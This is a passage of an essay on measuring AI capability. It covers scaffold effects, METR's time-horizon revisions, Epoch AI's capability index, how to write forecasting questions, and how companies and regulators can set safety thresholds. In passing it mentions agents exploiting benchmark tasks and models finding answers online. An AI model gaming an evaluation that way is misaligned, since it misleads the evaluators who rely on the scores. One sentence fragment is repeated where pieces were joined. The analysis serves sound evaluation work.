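As CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 showed, a claim about the most that AI can do calls for the strongest fair setup, while a claim that one model beats another calls for the same setup for both models. For example, a claim in November 2026 that some commercial model has scored 95% on ARC-AGI-3 would be true by the Provider Adapter scores. A claim that OpenAI's best model beats Anthropic's would be false by the Standard harness scores, although the adapter scores would have supported it.

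This method works only if people agree on the claim before they see the scores. Otherwise each side can pick the claim that its preferred source supports.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't know how readers will use a result can report two scores, one from a standard setup and one from the strongest setup tried. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 97.4% in the scaffold where it did best. If the milestone were 80%, GPT-5.4 would have reached it only with a suitable scaffold. Opus 4.5 would have reached it in both setups, with scores of 82.1% and 89.7%, though the lower score has a standard error of about 6 points because the benchmark has only 39 tasks.

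The two ends of such a range are not a confidence interval. The best of several setups scores highest partly by luck, as with Meta's private variants on Arena. If five scaffolds each had a true success rate of 80%, with independent results on 39 tasks, the best of the five would be expected to score about 7 points above their average. The evaluator should therefore report how many setups it tried and what they cost, and rerun the best one.

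### Rerunning old models: METR's time horizon

Rerunning old models on a new version of a benchmark separates progress in the models from changes in the test. METR did this in January 2026 for its time horizon metric, which many forecasters use to track AI progress.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long human experts take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

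In an analysis of its method, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be one hour.

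Results varied widely around the average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What version 1.1 changed

METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the tasks. It also moved to different evaluation software. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

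| Model | Horizon, version 1.0 | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5 would have missed a three-hour milestone on version 1.0 and reached it on version 1.1. Neither result would have been conclusive, because the newer estimate's 95% confidence interval, 117 to 480 minutes, includes values on both sides of three hours.

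The reruns matter most for comparisons over time. The horizon of Opus 4.5 is 91 times that of the first GPT-4 on version 1.1, and 54 times on version 1.0. Someone who compared GPT-4's version 1.0 estimate with Opus 4.5's version 1.1 estimate would get a ratio of 59 and miss most of the revision's effect.

METR also tested the software separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. On those tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with either program (116 and 119 minutes), so the new tasks probably account for its higher estimate.

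Estimates of the pace of progress moved too. The last column converts METR's doubling times into growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, then 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, then 17-fold |

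The match in the first row is less reassuring because METR didn't rerun the earliest models and used those models' old estimates in both lines. In the other rows, the two versions also cover slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably span a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may be due to the choice of tasks.

The starting year affects the growth estimate even more than the version does. With version 1.1, a forecaster could defend any rate from 7-fold to 17-fold a year, depending on whether they start the trend in 2023 or 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after the revision, puts current growth at about tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of three years until AGI.

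### How firm the revised estimates are

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. METR's later analysis of its method showed that the choice of tasks could also matter. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, so it would have reached a milestone of an eight-hour working day only if the public tasks counted. A few machine-learning tasks caused most of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

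The formula can even give a model a shorter horizon when it does better. When METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

A benchmark's trend can be more reliable than its absolute values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not vary the mix of tasks, and METR's own revision showed that changing the mix can shift the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

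Equal ratios of time may not mean equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

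### Linking benchmarks statistically

Rerunning is impossible when a company has withdrawn an old model, and it can't compare models that took entirely different tests. Item response theory, the method from educational testing that CAISI used on DeepSeek V4, can. Epoch AI's version works with whole benchmarks rather than single tasks, and the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

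where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR's formula has the same shape, but it takes difficulty from human times, while this method works it out from the models' results.

Consider three invented models and two benchmarks.

| | Basic | Hard |
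|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | not tested | 62% |

This example sets both slopes to 1 and the difficulty of Basic to 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. Capability minus difficulty then equals ln(score/(1 − score)), so the Basic scores put A's capability at about 1.0 and B's at about 2.0. Since B scores 50% on Hard, the difficulty of Hard must equal B's capability, 2.0. C scores 62% on Hard, which puts its capability 0.5 above that difficulty, at 2.5. The method ranks C above A, although they never took the same test, and predicts that C would score about 92% on Basic.

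In this example, the estimates of Hard's difficulty and C's capability both depend on B. Suppose a poor scaffold lowered B's score on Hard, which should have been 62%. Hard's difficulty would then be 1.5 and C's capability 2.0, the same as B's. The method therefore needs many models tested in comparable ways on more than one benchmark.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method to 41 benchmarks, linking them through models that have been tested on several. It can therefore track progress after models have reached the top of older tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

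, the paper behind the index, uses the same scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

A model with one capability level can get very different scores on different benchmarks. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort as scoring 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, with an index value of about 142. The index accounts for the gap by FrontierMath's difficulty, because other models show a similar gap.

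A single index that combines benchmarks is useful only to the extent that they rank models in the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. It cautions that an old model and a new one tend to rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. The index is therefore better for showing progress over several years than for comparing two rival models released in the same month.

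### Errors that averaging leaves in

Averaging benchmarks reduces independent errors but not errors the benchmarks share. If each of 41 scores is typically off by 5 points in a random direction, their simple average is typically off by only about 5/√41, or 0.8 points. But if training on material resembling all 41 benchmarks raises every score by 5 points, the average is also 5 points too high, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help. In the DeepSeek case, averaging the six benchmarks on which the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 would only have made the match look more certain.

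Benchmarks can also share a limitation, since most use self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, which are easier to grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios suggest that an index of self-contained tasks is a poor guide to the length of ordinary research tasks a model can handle, though they don't measure an error in either source, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

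An index can also disagree with other kinds of evidence. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text broke from their earlier trend, while ECI and another capability measure, MCI, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, the sources may be measuring different things, and averaging them would hide that.

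### What forecasters should specify

A forecasting question needs a named benchmark version, a cutoff date, a rule about which systems count, and a fallback source. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had problems with each of these.

One of the survey's questions concerned OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI's review of the survey gave the year's best score as 66.3%, but changed it to 72.6% after publication. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. It would also have changed the answer to a yes-or-no question about reaching 70% from No to Yes. OSWorld itself also kept changing. An update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth rely on live web pages. A question should therefore specify a dated version of the benchmark and how long after the cutoff a corrected score can still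 change the result.

The rule about systems should cover models that nobody has tested. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, the survey used a score of 1.13 from Gemini 3 Pro, which had attempted only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The survey question measured the best published score, which may not have been the best achievable.

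A fallback source would not have settled every question. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the organisers could not settle the question. For such cases, organisers should state in advance when they will cancel a question.

### The survey's clause on successor versions

AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizon, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces its rules. Under these rules, a new METR task set replaces the old one if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". The judge, named as Eli Lifland, may include a model released in 2026 but tested later if the delay gave it no unfair advantage. Lifland was also the judge for the 2025 survey and for that reason stayed anonymous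 on its leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The clause is better than none, but "comparable difficulty" is hard to judge. Version 1.1 might not have qualified, since results for four of the seven models that METR lists on both versions changed by more than 25%. Under a clearer rule, METR or someone else would run the same models on both versions, and the successor would count only if the typical change stayed below a stated limit.

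The clause may soon matter because METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks of the old kind would probably satisfy the clause, but open-ended tasks might not if they are harder for models than older tasks of the same length.

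Even a clean successor changes what a forecast means. A trader on Manifold noticed that version 1.1 had raised the horizons of late 2025, which makes growth during 2026 look slower. Doubling every three months for a year means a 16-fold increase. Starting from the old estimate for Opus 4.5, that leads to 77 hours, and from the new one to 85. (The market fits a line through several models, so this is only approximate.)

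A measure can also stop working before the cutoff date. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) called version 1.1 of its test nearly saturated in its February progress report, and warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The test therefore could not reliably measure most of the outcomes that Cotra considered likely.

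The forecast also needs a fixed version. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared METR's results, after adjusting for version 1.1, with the project's own scenario of rapid progress. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's model, which is about on schedule, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the project had published with an error, which is well behind.

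A question that avoids most of these problems might read: "Will Epoch AI list a score of at least 95% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, version 2, by 31 December 2027, for a model that the public could use by that date? Corrections published within 60 days count. If Epoch AI stops running the test, a score from another evaluator counts if the evaluator used the same problems and gave the model one attempt at each. Otherwise the question is cancelled."

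The best objection to precise rules is that they can settle the wrong question. A forecast tied to the first version of FrontierMath would have depended on the benchmark's errors as well as the models' mathematical ability. This is a real drawback, but loose rules would have left people arguing over the judge's opinion after they had placed their bets. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking a second question about the corrected or successor version, though this divides forecasters' attention.

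### When a company should act

For a safety decision, a company should act on the highest credible score. Suppose its threshold is 50%, its own test gives 42%, and an outside evaluator gets 61% from the same model with a better scaffold. The company should treat the threshold as reached, because a real user could find that scaffold too. It should relax the safeguards only if it can show that the 61% doesn't reflect the model's ability, for example because the agent found the answers online. Averaging the two scores would give 51.5%, which doesn't describe how the model performs in either setup.

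A reasonable standard is to call a score credible only if the evaluator identified the model, kept the full record of the runs, checked for leaked answers and could repeat the result. This goes a little further than OpenAI's practice of treating its own results as a lower bound, because it also covers how the company should treat other evaluators' results.

The best objection to using the highest score is that it can only go up. With enough evaluators and attempts, someone will eventually get a score above any threshold through luck or contamination, and the company will restrict a harmless and useful model. The harm is greatest when the model helps people defend their systems. A company can limit this harm by making its first response temporary and setting a deadline to rerun the evaluation on new tasks. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it replaced the flaws that the model might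 have remembered. The rule should apply only to safety decisions. In advertising, a company should give the standard score beside its best one, because there it has an incentive to overstate the model's capability.

A policy should also name the measure used to decide whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a developer meets it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In the document for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from a METR report that Anthropic had already met it.

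The report found that, on an internal version of ECI, progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. As Cotra describes them, the policy and the report use different baselines. The policy uses the fastest period before AI made a difference, while the report uses the preceding year, which may not have been that period. Anthropic's version of ECI also adds many internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, with few links between the two sets, so outsiders can't compare its values with the public index. A policy that named the index, its version and the baseline period would have left less room for disagreement.

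Companies should disclose enough for others to repeat a test: the exact model, the prompt, the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, the cost, and any tasks left out. Epoch AI, for example, publishes the code for most of the benchmarks it runs, along with logs of each model's answers and how it scored them. It blocks automated programs from reading the logs so that the questions don't leak into training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes only the logs for the public problems.

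The strongest objection to disclosure is that some details are dangerous or commercially valuable. A scaffold that brings out a model's best hacking could help an attacker. For tests of dangerous abilities, the company should publish the scores and general conditions, and give the full record to an outside evaluator.

### What regulators can name

If a rule names a benchmark, a company can run the test and know whether the rule applies. But a law usually takes longer to change than a benchmark takes to become outdated, and METR's version 1.1 was nearly saturated within about a month. Naming a benchmark also gives every developer a reason to train for that test. And because of FrontierMath's answer key, even a perfect model might have missed a legal threshold of 60%.

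If a law names an evaluator, the tests can change without a new law, but the evaluator needs time, staff and access. METR says that its time horizon evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some releases. Its list of recent models without a time horizon estimate included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Access can be limited even when the company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far its findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers couldn't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

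Requiring a procedure is the most flexible choice and the one closest to current law in the EU and California. A regulator can require companies to test with strong scaffolds, record the conditions and explain conflicting results, without prescribing a particular test. But two companies can follow the same procedure and reach different verdicts, and each can choose the benchmarks that suit it.

The best arrangement is probably a law that requires a procedure and names an evaluator to settle conflicts, combined with a public, dated list of benchmarks that the evaluator maintains. A high score on a listed benchmark would trigger a closer review but wouldn't decide the outcome. The evaluator would have full access to the company's results, publish its reasons, and describe anything it had to withhold. Parts of this already have supporters. The international network of government evaluators recommends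 consistent grading, with test conditions that suit the purpose, and Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish audits of their tests alongside the scores.

The best objection is that this gives one body a great deal of discretion. Companies couldn't be sure how it would rule, and a fault in its methods would affect every decision. A right of appeal to a second evaluator would help with individual mistakes, if that evaluator used different tasks and its own scaffold. If both relied on the same benchmarks, their agreement would be little evidence that the benchmarks were right.
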